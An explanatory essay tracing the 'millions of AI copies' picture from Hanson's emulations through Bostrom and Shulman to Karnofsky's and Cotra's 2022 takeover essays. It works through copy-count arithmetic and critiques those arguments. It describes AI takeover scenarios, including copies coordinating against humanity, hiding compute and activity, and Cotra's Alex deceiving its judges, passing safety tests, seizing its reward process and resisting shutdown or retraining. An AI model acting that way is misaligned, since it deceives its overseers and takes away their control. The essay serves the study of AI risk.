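# The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the millions-of-copies picture of AI: origins and spread

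## What the image says, and its forerunners before 2022

Since about 2022, many people who write about advanced AI have pictured it as a workforce. A company trains one AI model, then runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies at once, each working quickly and skillfully on its own task with the same learned knowledge. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the picture its best-known name in October 2024, when he summed up six properties of the AI he expected as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already calculated how many copies of a model its developer could run and argued that their numbers alone could put humanity in danger. Most elements of this picture are much older, and writers were already discussing copied digital workers in the 1990s.

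### Four claims

The picture combines four claims: very many copies run at once (number), each works faster than a person (speed), each is at least as able as a human expert (ability), and the copies act together (coordination). These claims are logically separate. A bank's customer-service chatbot may hold ten thousand conversations at once without having an expert's ability. A system that proved one deep theorem a month would have ability without number or speed. The word "country" doesn't settle whether the copies act together, since a country has a government but also lawsuits and rival parties.

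The hope that AI will cure diseases depends on the copies being numerous, fast and capable, but requires only about as much coordination as a good research institute has. Fears that AI will seize power depend on the copies acting together against the people who run them, though they could perhaps be less capable. Two authors can therefore describe the workforce in nearly the same words and disagree about most of what matters in it.

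### How a training run turns into a head count

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. The model processes an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a word or part of one), and after every batch the training program adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly more accurate. Later stages of training reward the model for solving problems. The finished parameters are stored in a file. Copying the model means loading that file onto more chips, which costs almost nothing compared with training. Running it means feeding in a request and computing the reply one token at a time. One loaded set of parameters can serve many requests at once, so the "copies" that people count are working sessions, not necessarily separate files.

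Training takes a lot of computation because the volume of text is so large, though each prediction takes little. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. A model with a trillion parameters thus needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to produce a token, and a copy that produces 50 tokens a second needs 10^14 operations per second. The cluster of chips that trained the model had to process tens of trillions of tokens in a few months, which means millions of tokens every second. A single copy processes far fewer, so after training the same cluster can run a great many copies at once.

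The arithmetic needs two quantities. Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) that went into training. Running cost is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) that keep one copy working. Then:

simultaneous copies = (training compute ÷ training time) ÷ running cost

copy-years = training compute ÷ (running cost × seconds in a year)

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a developer uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model over 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster performs about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s, the same cluster can run about 580,000 copies at once. The second formula gives about 160,000 copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy working for one year.

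The 160,000 copy-years are the work that 580,000 copies would do in 100 days, which is what the training compute would have produced if the developer had used it to run the model instead. Running those copies on the cluster for a whole year would produce 580,000 copy-years. If the developer had used twice as many chips and finished training in 50 days, the number of simultaneous copies would double to about 1.16 million, but the copy-years would still be 160,000.

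The running cost matters as much as the training compute, and authors know it far less well. At 10^13 FLOP/s per copy the illustration yields 5.8 million copies; at 10^15 it yields 58,000. One might expect the size of the model to matter too, but on the rule of thumb it cancels. Write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens, T for the training time in seconds and r for the tokens that each copy produces per second:

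copies = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ (2Nr) = 3D ÷ (Tr)

A bigger model costs more per copy, but it also took a proportionately bigger cluster to train on the same text in the same time. (The rule fits the reading of text better than the later stages of training, in which the model spends much of its compute writing out attempts at problems.)

Because r is in the denominator, running each copy faster means running fewer copies on the same chips. Fifty tokens a second is more than ten times the pace of ordinary speech. If every copy ran at the pace of speech, the same chips could in principle run several million of them. Giving up copies to gain speed works less well, because each token depends on the ones before it. Extra chips can add copies almost without limit, but they can speed up a single copy only so far. An author who multiplies a large number of copies by a large speed-up should therefore say whether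 the copy count already assumes that speed.

The formula also leaves things out, and most of the omissions make the count too high. It ignores memory. The chips must hold the parameters and a running record of the text in every session, and they may run out of memory before they reach the limit of their computing speed. The formula also assumes that the chips are as busy when running the model as they were in training. They are usually less busy, because the model writes one token at a time and the hardware has to fetch the parameters again at each step, leaving its arithmetic units idle. If running the model used the chips a quarter as well as training did, the 580,000 copies would shrink to about 145,000. Long inputs add more computation, because in the standard design the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and a copy that works for days on one project accumulates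 many tokens. An estimate of this kind is good to within a factor of about ten, and it covers only the number and speed of the copies, not their ability or coordination.

### Singleton, multipolar, and why the copies fit neither

The debate about coordination borrows two terms from political thought about the far future, "singleton" and "multipolar world". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the first. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several independent agencies hold significant power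 and none dominates.

A singleton can consist of any number of minds, because its definition concerns only who rules. Bostrom allows it to contain an enormous variety of agents with disparate goals, and he even counts a population that has merely converged on the same values as one "agency" in his broad sense. By that standard, a million copies with the same values are one agency before they exchange any messages. They would form a singleton only if that agency also stood above everybody else. A million copies that draft contracts on rented chips, while rival companies run millions of copies of other models, do not rule anyone.

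"Multipolar" also fits badly because it presupposes independence. Copies with the same parameters share habits of reasoning and blind spots, so a flaw or an unwanted aim in one is probably present in all. The differences among a thousand human contractors give an employer some protection, but a thousand copies give much less.

Two copies can have "the same values" and still work against each other. If both are disposed to serve whoever gives them instructions, they may end up opposed when their users are on opposite sides of a lawsuit. Identical parameters determine, apart from chance, what each copy would do in a given situation, but the copies are in different situations. Whether they would still join forces is an empirical question about particular systems, and the older literature mostly assumed the answer.

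### Number: one worker, copied

That literature began with simulated human brains. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson, who later became an economist at George Mason University, supposed that artificial intelligence might prove too hard to design, and that engineers might use a cruder method instead. They would take a human brain apart, record each small unit and its connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. The model (an "upload", later an "emulation" or "em") would behave as the person did, although nobody understood how it thought. Hanson saw that the largest consequence would be copying. A copy of an upload needs no childhood or schooling, so the population of workers could grow as fast as factories could make hardware, provided that somebody paid for it.

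Hanson gave the example of a contract lawyer who agrees to any copy that can earn enough to find its life worth living. Investors will then lend the money for more copies until the wage for contract law falls to about the lowest she will accept, and copies of her will make up a large share of all contract lawyers. He compared the economics to those of software, in that the first worker costs a lot to train and each further copy is priced well above the small cost of making it. He also assumed that running a brain at ordinary speed takes 10^15 instructions per second. If an instruction counts as one FLOP, the cluster in the illustration above could run 58,000 of his lawyers.

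Hanson's 1994 account therefore contains nearly all of the claim about number, and also the claim about speed, since his uploads could run at many times the human rate. But they have only ordinary human ability, and he suspected that a large family of copies would do badly in trades that reward creativity, because its members think alike. He left the question of coordination open, writing that some families of copies might be very loyal and others "might fight constantly".

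Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the point about copying to designed AI as well as to uploads. He noted that once the first artificial mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. He added that efficiency might favour putting all the computing power into one super-intellect, a reservation that later users of the image seldom repeat. For the next decade, much writing on AI risk took a single growing mind as its main case and treated copies as a detail.

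Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expanded the essay into a book about a whole economy of emulations, or "ems", that combines number, speed and ability. An employer trains one em for a job and copies it a million times. The typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed. Competition selects so hard among the people available for scanning that ems are about as elite as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Hanson again used the example of a lawyer, telling Gizmodo that one could train a single good lawyer and make a billion copies. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the billions, perhaps trillions, of members of each family might all descend from about a thousand scanned brains. If the ems were instances of a model, this would be close to a datacentre full of geniuses, though Hanson expected designed AI to be less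 than halfway to human ability when the first ems arrived.

The book also describes a tradeoff between the number of ems and their speed. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so an employer can run one em at a thousand times human speed or a thousand ems at human speed for about the same money. Short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work. An em creates them at the start of a working day, and they end or retire when the task is done.

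### Speed and ability: the fast civilisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a similar picture with hardly any copying in it. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand. One night the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. The first message takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next comes ten years later. Humanity has all the time it needs to think, and eventually infers that it lives in a simulation and that slow, rather dim beings outside are sending it pictures. It works out their physics and psychology, talks them into granting internet access, and orders the ingredients for nanomachines from one of their laboratories through an unsuspecting middleman. Between the first conversation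 and the senders' defeat, three days pass for the senders and half a billion years for the people inside, a ratio of about 60 billion to one.

The fast civilisation stands for an AI and the slow senders for its makers. Yudkowsky's stated moral is about ability: even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his evidence, and a better mind would need far less data than people suppose. The rest of the plot depends on speed. The story adds little to the idea of many AIs and, a little oddly, uses a population of billions as a metaphor for one machine. Copies appear once, when most people go into cold storage and leave Earth in the care of nine supergeniuses, "clones, known to work well together". Yudkowsky simply assumes coordination, and everyone keeps to a plan for millions of years. Still, the story compares an AI to an entire society of very clever people thinking quickly inside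 a box, sixteen years before Amodei's phrase, though the resemblance alone is not evidence of borrowing.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separated ideas that the story had combined. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises his three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence does things that humans in practice cannot do at all. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry, using the book's definition, describes it as at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The three forms closely match the claims about speed, number and ability, each taken to an extreme. Bostrom thought each form could eventually build the others, so in the long run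 it would matter little which came first.

In the short run, the difference between speed and numbers may matter a good deal. The reading group's post gives the example of searching for one fact on the internet. A person who runs ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. The post argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, because a group must divide the task and spend effort on communication. Its one exception is that members of a group may know different things and approach a problem differently. Copies of one model start with less of that variety than any human group has. If the argument is right, a million copies at human speed are less useful than one would expect from their number.

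### Coordination: superorganisms and clans

Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the same institute, was the first of these writers to treat coordination as needing an argument. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) cites Hanson's scenario and points out that the most profitable way to use an emulation in it is to keep deleting it. An employer saves the worker's state at its sharpest moment, starts a copy from that state whenever a short task comes up, and deletes the copy when the task is done. Shulman guessed that this could raise output severalfold on tasks of under an hour. But a copy that cares about its own survival would rather escape. Emulations that accept deletion for the sake of the group, which he calls superorganisms, would therefore outcompete those that do not, and in an unregulated market they would become most of the population.

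The same willingness also keeps the copies' loyalties from diverging with experience. Their loyalties start out identical, and if every copy goes back to the saved state after a short period of work, there is no time for drift. A ruler could test one emulation exhaustively and then copy it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all think alike, with one officer for every other resident if necessary. Two rival states could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams, with each side trusting its own copies. Shulman concluded that emulations make a singleton easier to form than one would otherwise expect. He saw that as a danger if the singleton had bad values and as a benefit where it prevented ruinous competition.

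In this argument, copies cooperate only because they have a particular kind of motive, which selection, training and regular deletion keep in place. Emulations of selfish people would not behave this way, even though they would be just as identical to one another. The mechanism does not depend on brains, and Shulman made the case for intelligent software in general in a talk at Oxford in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. A language model's sessions already resemble his short-lived workers in one respect, since each starts from the same parameters and most end with the task.

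The influence here is documented. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences*, a survey of the field, credits Hanson with analysing the economics of copied minds and Shulman with analysing how such minds could coordinate better. Hanson responded to Shulman's paper in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He read it as an additional supporting argument for a thesis he attributed to Yudkowsky's institute, that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world.

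Hanson's book describes the alternative he had in mind. All copies of one original form a "clan". Members trust their clan more than people today trust an identical twin, and clans discourage quarrels between members. But there are about a thousand leading clans, and nobody rules over all of them. They compete for jobs, make and break coalitions inside firms and cities, and sometimes go to war. Of the older scenarios, this multipolar world is perhaps the closest to a market in which a few companies each run millions of copies of their own model.

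Bostrom's discussion in *Superintelligence* is shorter and more confident. In the passage that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he lists ten advantages of digital minds, three of which concern copies. Software can be duplicated exactly to fill all available hardware. A "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, avoids the disagreements that make human organisations inefficient. And a billion copies could synchronise their databases every hour, so that each would know what the others had just learned. But the common goal is part of the definition of a copy clan, and the passage gives no reason to think that copies will share one. The hourly exchange also needs a common format for memories, which Bostrom says the first emulations would lack. Present-day models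 would need something similar, because copies share what the model learned in training but do not automatically share what each learns at work.

The reading group's *Superintelligence 18* summarises another part of the same book, in which Bostrom describes a multipolar world populated by cheaply copied emulations. Biological humans in that world might live poorly, and the digital minds might be much like slaves.

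### From emulated brains to trained models

Until about 2020 the workers in these scenarios were mostly scanned people. That explains why they had human motives, why Shulman worried about their fear of death, and why nobody derived their number from the computing used in training, since they had been educated during a human life, before the scan. Deep learning, the method of training large networks on data, changed the starting point to a system that took a vast amount of computing to create but little to run.

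In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), a series of posts on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named replication as one route from a single human-level AI to superintelligence. A duplicate has all the skills and knowledge of the original, and running it is likely to take many times less compute than training did. This difference in compute became the modern basis for expecting many copies. Ngo expected the copies to divide hard problems among themselves, a weaker form of coordination than the self-sacrifice Shulman described. He called the result a "collective" AGI, explicitly borrowing Bostrom's term, and the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry lists two of his posts from that year directly below Bostrom's book. Ngo went further than Bostrom by treating a large group of copies as the default way superintelligence would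 arrive, whereas earlier writers had mostly presented it as one form among several.

In 2021, Karnofsky asked how such a population would change history. In *The Duplicator*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he considers what would happen to the economy if there were a machine that made instant copies of a person, like the one in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. He draws on a standard idea in growth theory: more people have more ideas, ideas produce more resources, and for most of history more resources meant more people, so growth led to more growth. This cycle stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. A duplicator would restart it, and growth could become explosive. The argument depends entirely on the number of copies, who are ordinary people working at ordinary speed and need only the coordination of a normal economy.

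A few weeks later he replaced the comic-book machine with AI. He called the system PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", and argued that it could remove the same bottleneck, the limited supply of human researchers, without copying any humans. He also said such systems might have aims of their own that conflicted with their makers' aims. By the end of 2021, then, the imagined workforce was made up of trained models doing research. Ngo had compared the cost of training models with the cost of running them without giving figures, and Karnofsky supplied figures in 2022.

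## The 2022 takeover essays: danger from numbers without superintelligence

In June 2022 Karnofsky published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He estimated the size of the imagined AI workforce and asked whether it could beat humanity in a fight. He was writing for readers who believed that only a superintelligence could take over the world, or who found the whole idea comical. In July Ajeya Cotra, who worked for him at Open Philanthropy, published a longer essay about a company that loses control of a huge number of copies of its own model. Both started from many copies rather than a single godlike machine, but they implicitly disagreed about why large numbers of copies would be dangerous.

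### A war with the motive left out

By "defeat" Karnofsky meant that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asked who would win if, for some odd reason, people kept building AI systems with human-like skills in planning and research, and these systems coordinated to overthrow humanity. He did not argue in this essay that they would want to.

He took things in this order because he reasoned that very few things on Earth could end civilisation if they tried, so anyone who accepts that AI could do it should already be worried, and should expect whoever builds it to explain why it is safe. He expected to talk at cross purposes with anyone who does not accept it in almost any conversation about AI. The method usefully isolates one question, but readers have to make two large assumptions, that the AI systems have hostile aims and that they work together.

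The usual case for an AI takeover relied on what Bostrom had called "cognitive superpowers". An AI with these powers would redesign itself, break into computers everywhere, manipulate people at will and invent decisive weapons. Karnofsky found this plausible but thought the danger didn't depend on it. He imagined a system without a body that could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Many such systems together might outnumber humans and command more resources. Of the four claims behind the image, his argument depends on number and coordination but not speed, though it assumes a fairly high level of ability. He compared the copies to unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders, so "human-level" here means the level of a strong professional.

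### Three hundred million copy-years

His figures come from a report known as "biological anchors", in which Cotra had tried to forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. The term means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, mainly by automating science and technology. Nobody knows how much computation such a system needs, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. Estimates of how much computation the brain performs suggest how much a model of similar ability might need to run. Cotra used the model's size to estimate how much experience it needs in training, and so how much computation the training takes. Cotra then compared that amount with what a rich developer could buy in each future year.

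The report was an attempt to put bounds on the problem. It did not amount to a prediction that transformative AI would arrive as one system from one enormous training run. Karnofsky read it that way to get a concrete example, and said so in a footnote. He supposed that the system arrives around 2036, which he considered fairly early, that training it takes 10^30 FLOP, and that one copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Dividing training compute by running cost, as in the formula for copy-years, gives:

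10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds of work

10^16 seconds ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 317 million copy-years

Karnofsky rounded this to about 300 million years of work and described it as several hundred million copies running for about a year each. He did not specify how many would run at once. A cluster that trained the model in a year could run about 317 million copies at once, and one that trained it in 100 days could run nearly 1.2 billion.

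He wrote that there would be over 1,000 times as many copies as employees at Intel or Google, and over 100 times as many as there are active and reserve members of the US armed forces. The copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, which he put at about 5 billion.

The number of copies depends on how much compute each one needs. If each needs ten times as much, at 10^15 FLOP/s, the compute used for training could run only about 32 million copies for a year. They would outnumber Google's staff by a factor of over 100 and the US armed forces by over 10, but would equal less than 1 per cent of working-age people. That would still be an extraordinary workforce for one company to own, but it would hardly rival humanity in numbers, and nearly all the danger would have to come from later growth.

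This higher-compute case is plausible, because 10^15 FLOP/s was the biological anchors report's central estimate of the compute needed to run each copy. Karnofsky chose a tenth of that, well within the report's margin of error, to match a world in which AI arrives early. He added that the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his own, since they also imply a much bigger training run. The table shows what that requires.

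| Training compute | Copy-years at 10^14 FLOP/s per copy | Copy-years at 10^15 FLOP/s per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 10^30 FLOP | 317 million | 32 million |
| 10^31 FLOP | 3.2 billion | 317 million |

At the central estimate of the compute needed to run each copy, the copies outnumber Karnofsky's only if training takes more than 10^31 FLOP. His own training figure was already a generous estimate of the compute a developer could use, at ten times the report's central estimate of what would be available in 2036. It was also an optimistic estimate of what the task requires, at roughly the 30th percentile of the requirement in the report's "short horizon" version, which assumes that a model can learn mainly from tasks whose results come back quickly.

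The more compute a system takes to train, the more copies its developer can run when training ends, because the chips used for training can then run copies. That is why Karnofsky could say that a date later than 2036 would only make his numbers larger. The hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used earlier to illustrate the formula, is 2,000 times smaller than his. If each copy takes the same compute to run, it gives 160,000 copy-years, about the workforce of one very large technology company. If researchers find a way to train human-level AI with much less compute, the first developer to use it will start with far fewer than 300 million copies. The 300 million figure therefore depends on a guess about how much compute the first human-level system will take to train.

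Someone also has to pay to run the copies. A developer that owns its chips can use them for this once training ends, but one that rented them may have spent its whole budget on training. This is probably a minor problem, because investors who funded a speculative training run would presumably pay as much again to use a model that had turned out to do the work of a scientist. Other buyers could join them as chips grew cheaper.

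### How the copies pay for more copies

Karnofsky regarded the 300 million as a starting point. The copies could do paid work, and their owner could spend the income on hardware to run more copies. They could also research how to use computing power more efficiently. If they halved the computing power each copy needed, the same chips would run twice as many copies, which could then do more research. Four doublings would take the population from 300 million to 4.8 billion, close to the number of working-age people on Earth.

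This is the argument of *The Duplicator* with AI in place of the comic-strip machine. Growth through income is limited by how fast chip factories and power stations can be built. Better algorithms avoid that limit, but research tends to get harder once people have found the easy improvements. If doubling the efficiency takes four times as much research as the previous doubling did, a doubled workforce will need twice as long to achieve it. Karnofsky claimed only that the loop could lead to explosive growth in the number of copies, and he did not estimate in the essay how long that might take.

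He also said that a huge population of AIs, each able to earn much more than the average person, could have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He was too quick to conclude this, because one can't get the size of the virtual economy by multiplying the number of copies by a present-day salary. Hundreds of millions of extra quantitative traders would compete for much the same profits, so each would earn less than a quantitative trader does today. Hanson's contract lawyer, whose wage falls as her copies multiply, is a better guide to what a copy would be paid. Total output could still be enormous when pay per copy is low, because low wages make new uses of labour worthwhile.

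Karnofsky's strongest argument is a comparison that doesn't depend on wages. He imagined another planet with a population of highly skilled humans, about as large as ours and growing fast, who were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thought people would take that threat seriously, and that they should take a large population of disembodied AIs just as seriously. The comparison is fair if the reader accepts that the AIs would be trying to bring down civilisation, which he had assumed at the outset.

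### Magma and Alex

Karnofsky had promised to discuss motives in later posts. In July, Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* described in detail how ordinary training methods could produce an AI that wants to take over. She argued that takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is more likely than not if three assumptions hold.

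Cotra called one of her three assumptions "racing forward", in which companies train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat humanity. The second is that "human feedback on diverse tasks", or HFDT, "scales far". In HFDT, a large model practises many kinds of task and learns from scores that human judges or automatic tests assign. It scales far if larger models and harder tasks are enough to produce AI that can do frontier science on its own. The third is a "naive safety effort", in which companies work hard to make their models well behaved from day to day but take only the most obvious steps against a takeover. Cotra thought the assumption about HFDT was plausible enough to study. She adopted the other two without believing them, to see what would happen if nobody did anything special.

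In her story, a single company, Magma, trains a single model, Alex, to do everything that a scientist or engineer can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate people using computers. It then practises on mathematics puzzles, games, programming and business advice, and training adjusts it to earn higher scores. By the end it understands a great deal about its situation, including how the people who score its work think and what mistakes they make.

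In Cotra's account, this knowledge helps Alex score well because the judges make mistakes. When they hold a false belief, an answer that agrees with them scores better than a true one. She imagines the medieval Church training Alex and marking it down for saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. Training therefore rewards a policy of looking good to the judges and being honest only when honesty also looks good. She calls this "playing the training game". While Alex is in the laboratory, the harm is modest, much like the flattery and corner-cutting of an ambitious employee. Magma looks for bad behaviour, penalises whatever it finds, and eventually has a model that passes every safety test.

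Magma then deploys "hundreds of thousands or millions" of copies. Cotra did not calculate this number, but in a footnote she tied it, as Karnofsky did, to the amount of computation used in training. Her range is far below his. If each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s, as he assumed, running a million copies for a year takes as much computation as a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly one three-hundredth of the run he assumed for 2036. The gap makes some sense because she often pictured her scenario in the late 2020s, which leaves less time for computing to become cheap.

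Speed, which Karnofsky left out, matters a lot in her version. Each copy can read thousands of pages or write hundreds of lines of code in a few minutes. Cotra based the expectation on a comparison between chips and brains:

- The brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP/s, the central estimate of the researcher Joe Carlsmith, and stores about 10^14 bytes if each synapse (a connection between nerve cells) holds one byte.
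- The A100, a leading AI chip in 2021, performs about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so about ten of them match the brain's computation. Each holds only about 8 × 10^10 bytes, however, so it takes about 1,000 of them to match its memory.
- A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would therefore occupy about 1,000 chips, and those chips could use every parameter roughly 100 times as often as a brain uses each synapse.

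On this estimate, a model the size of a brain could run about 100 times as fast as a brain. The calculation gives the total capacity of the chips, which a developer could instead use to run 100 slower copies that share the stored parameters. Hanson described the same tradeoff between speed and number of copies for his emulations. A single copy may also not be able to use all of the capacity. Cotra's argument still holds with a smaller speed-up, because Alex needs to be much faster than its overseers but not by any particular factor.

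The copies work on chips, robots and AI research, which starts the growth loop. Better chips and more income allow Magma to run more copies, and the AI research makes each copy cheaper and more capable. Cotra writes that Magma's datacentre would soon contain a "virtual civilization" more advanced than the human one outside. It takes in instructions and scores and puts out designs, software, orders for chemicals and financial transactions. The researchers who look inside are like a person from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022.

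At this point Magma can no longer judge individual decisions, like whether a particular factory should make more or fewer parts this quarter. It comes to score Alex on coarse questions instead, such as whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off. Under close supervision, Alex could score well mostly by doing what people wanted. Once people cannot follow events, Alex can score higher by taking control of whatever produces the scores and stopping anyone from taking it back. Cotra allowed that training might give Alex quite different aims, just as evolution gave humans desires for money and prestige as well as for children. She thought the conclusion would probably be the same, because Alex could pursue almost any aim more freely if humans could not retrain it or switch it off.

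### Power or understanding

Karnofsky and Cotra both imagine a large population of AI copies that grows by doing research, and in both essays humans lose. In Karnofsky's essay, numbers matter because they give the copies power. The copies earn, buy and build until they can overwhelm humans, and they could do so even if people knew exactly what was going on. Cotra's copies become dangerous because they do more work, faster, than anyone can check. She assumes that a successful takeover also needs power, but Alex's incentives change because its overseers understand less and less.

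A perfect lie detector for AI would stop Cotra's story early, since the judges could penalise every deception and training would no longer favour it. It would not help against Karnofsky's AIs, because he assumes from the start that they are hostile, and their advantage lies in their numbers. A strict limit on hardware would keep Karnofsky's AI population small, but in Cotra's story a few thousand very fast copies might still do more research than Magma's staff could follow. The two accounts therefore call for different precautions, and a reader may accept one account without the other.

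The essays also treat coordination differently. Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the copies coordinate. Cotra mostly implies it by giving all the copies one name and writing about what "Alex" wants, as though a million sessions had a single will. In a footnote, she does consider having copies of Alex expose one another's lies, a family of training methods that she says might work, but only if developers applied them with considerable caution. Whether copies of a real model would side with each other against their users is a separate question that evidence about real systems can help answer.

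Cotra wrote that the story was "not my mainline picture" of how transformative AI would arrive. She expected slower progress, specialised models that divide the work, and systems that companies keep training over many years of use, with no clear moment when a finished model is released. She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5 per cent, and thought that the sooner it came, the more it would resemble her story. She chose the simpler scenario partly because it made the argument about incentives easier to explain. She also wanted to change the minds of some machine-learning researchers who thought the scenario likelier than she did but saw less risk in it.

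The most simplified part of her story is the single finished model that goes to work in a million identical copies. She actually expected a workforce of different models that would keep changing and have less in common. She believed that her argument about the training game would still apply in that world, with complications. Few later users of the image mention that one of its best-known versions was a deliberate simplification.

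Cotra named Karnofsky as her manager, used his term PASTA and reprinted a diagram of the growth loop from his blog. Karnofsky thanked Carl Shulman for discussing his post and borrowed Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world with plenty of computing power and few AIs, where one escaped system could multiply quickly. Cotra thanked Shulman for introducing her to many of her key arguments, and credited Yudkowsky's writings among other influences. Shulman therefore links these essays to the earlier discussion of copied minds. The acknowledgements do not establish that either author drew on Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms, although its subject is closely related.

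### Objections and replies

Karnofsky answered the objection that an AI in a datacentre has no body by arguing that it could still persuade or pay people to act for it, operate machinery remotely, and make money through research and trading. This seems right, given how much a capable person can already arrange from a laptop. But showing that an AI could affect the physical world falls well short of showing that it could win a war there.

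Karnofsky granted that the AIs' task would be harder because people could turn off the servers, but he expected a large population of AIs to find computing power out of human reach, whether with the help of human allies or by hiding what they were doing. He also pointed out that, by then, companies would probably have spread AI through the whole economy because it was profitable. Cotra noted a further obstacle to a shutdown within a single firm. When deciding whether to switch Alex off for good, Magma would know that a competitor might soon deploy a similar system, perhaps with less care.

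Another hope is that rival AIs will keep each other in check, as rival states do. Karnofsky replied that if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, it doesn't matter how many companies or governments own them, only how the total strength of AIs compares with that of humans. This is true, but it assumes that one company's AIs would join forces with another's, which is what someone who proposes a balance of power doubts. The Cold Takes post offers that person very little. A footnote points out that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other, which explains how they could coordinate but not why they would.

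Warning signs might give people a chance to stop a takeover. Karnofsky guessed that there would be some, but he compared the situation to a revolution, in which a population stays quiet until it sees a chance to win and then moves quickly. Humans might also unite once they saw the danger, and nearly all of them would have the same interest in doing so, which is seldom true in a civil war.

Cotra worried more specifically that punishing a warning sign could hide the danger. Suppose Magma catches Alex in an early attempt to seize control and gives it a heavy penalty. The penalty teaches Alex to avoid attempts that Magma can detect and punish, but it doesn't discourage an attempt that would succeed, because nobody could punish Alex afterward. The visible misconduct stops, but Magma may have trained Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

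She also saw that the dispute would continue even if researchers stopped finding bad behaviour. Optimists could say that the training had worked, and pessimists could say that a clever model would look the same whether or not it had. This is a serious problem for anyone who proposes to rely on testing. It also makes her own prediction hard to refute, since good behaviour counts for little against it. She acknowledged that no obvious experiment would satisfy both sides, because nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to take over the world.

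Another difficulty is that Karnofsky set his example in 2036 but did not describe the years before it. At 2021 prices, when a dollar bought roughly 10^17 operations, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost about 10 trillion dollars, or a tenth of the world's annual output. Even if computing became 50 times cheaper by 2036, the run would still cost 200 billion dollars. Governments would surely take an interest in a project that large, and the United States and China might each see the other's success as a threat to its survival. In that case, the copies' owners might have them spend their first year on weapons, surveillance or a still more powerful AI instead of science and trading, and a rival state might try to sabotage the datacentre before the training was finished.

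International rivalry would probably make Karnofsky's sequence of events much less orderly without removing his main worry. A government that feared attack would build its datacentres to withstand missiles and power cuts, which would also make them harder to shut down if the AIs turned on their owners. Competition would give each side a reason to skimp on safety work.

It is also doubtful that anyone could put 300 million new workers to good use within a year. A firm that hired even a thousand researchers overnight would need to decide who does what, who checks the results and who reports to whom. Much valuable work also depends on steps that don't speed up when more people think about them. A new drug needs years of trials, and a new machine needs parts, factories and customers. These delays affect software and AI research less, so the copies would probably be most useful in those fields,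 which also produce more copies.

Karnofsky's defenders could answer the management problem by saying that some copies could supervise the rest. That might work well, but the humans at the top would then learn about the work mainly from the copies' reports, which is the problem Cotra raises. A takeover might also need far fewer than 300 million productive workers, since Cotra's scenario has perhaps a hundredth of that number.

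### Larger numbers in 2023

Karnofsky restated the argument a year later in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, an interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He was by then on leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety. He reminded listeners that he was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and credited her brother Dario with some of his views on how AI progresses. The two men therefore knew each other's thinking before Dario Amodei's essays appeared, but that doesn't show that Amodei took the image from Karnofsky.

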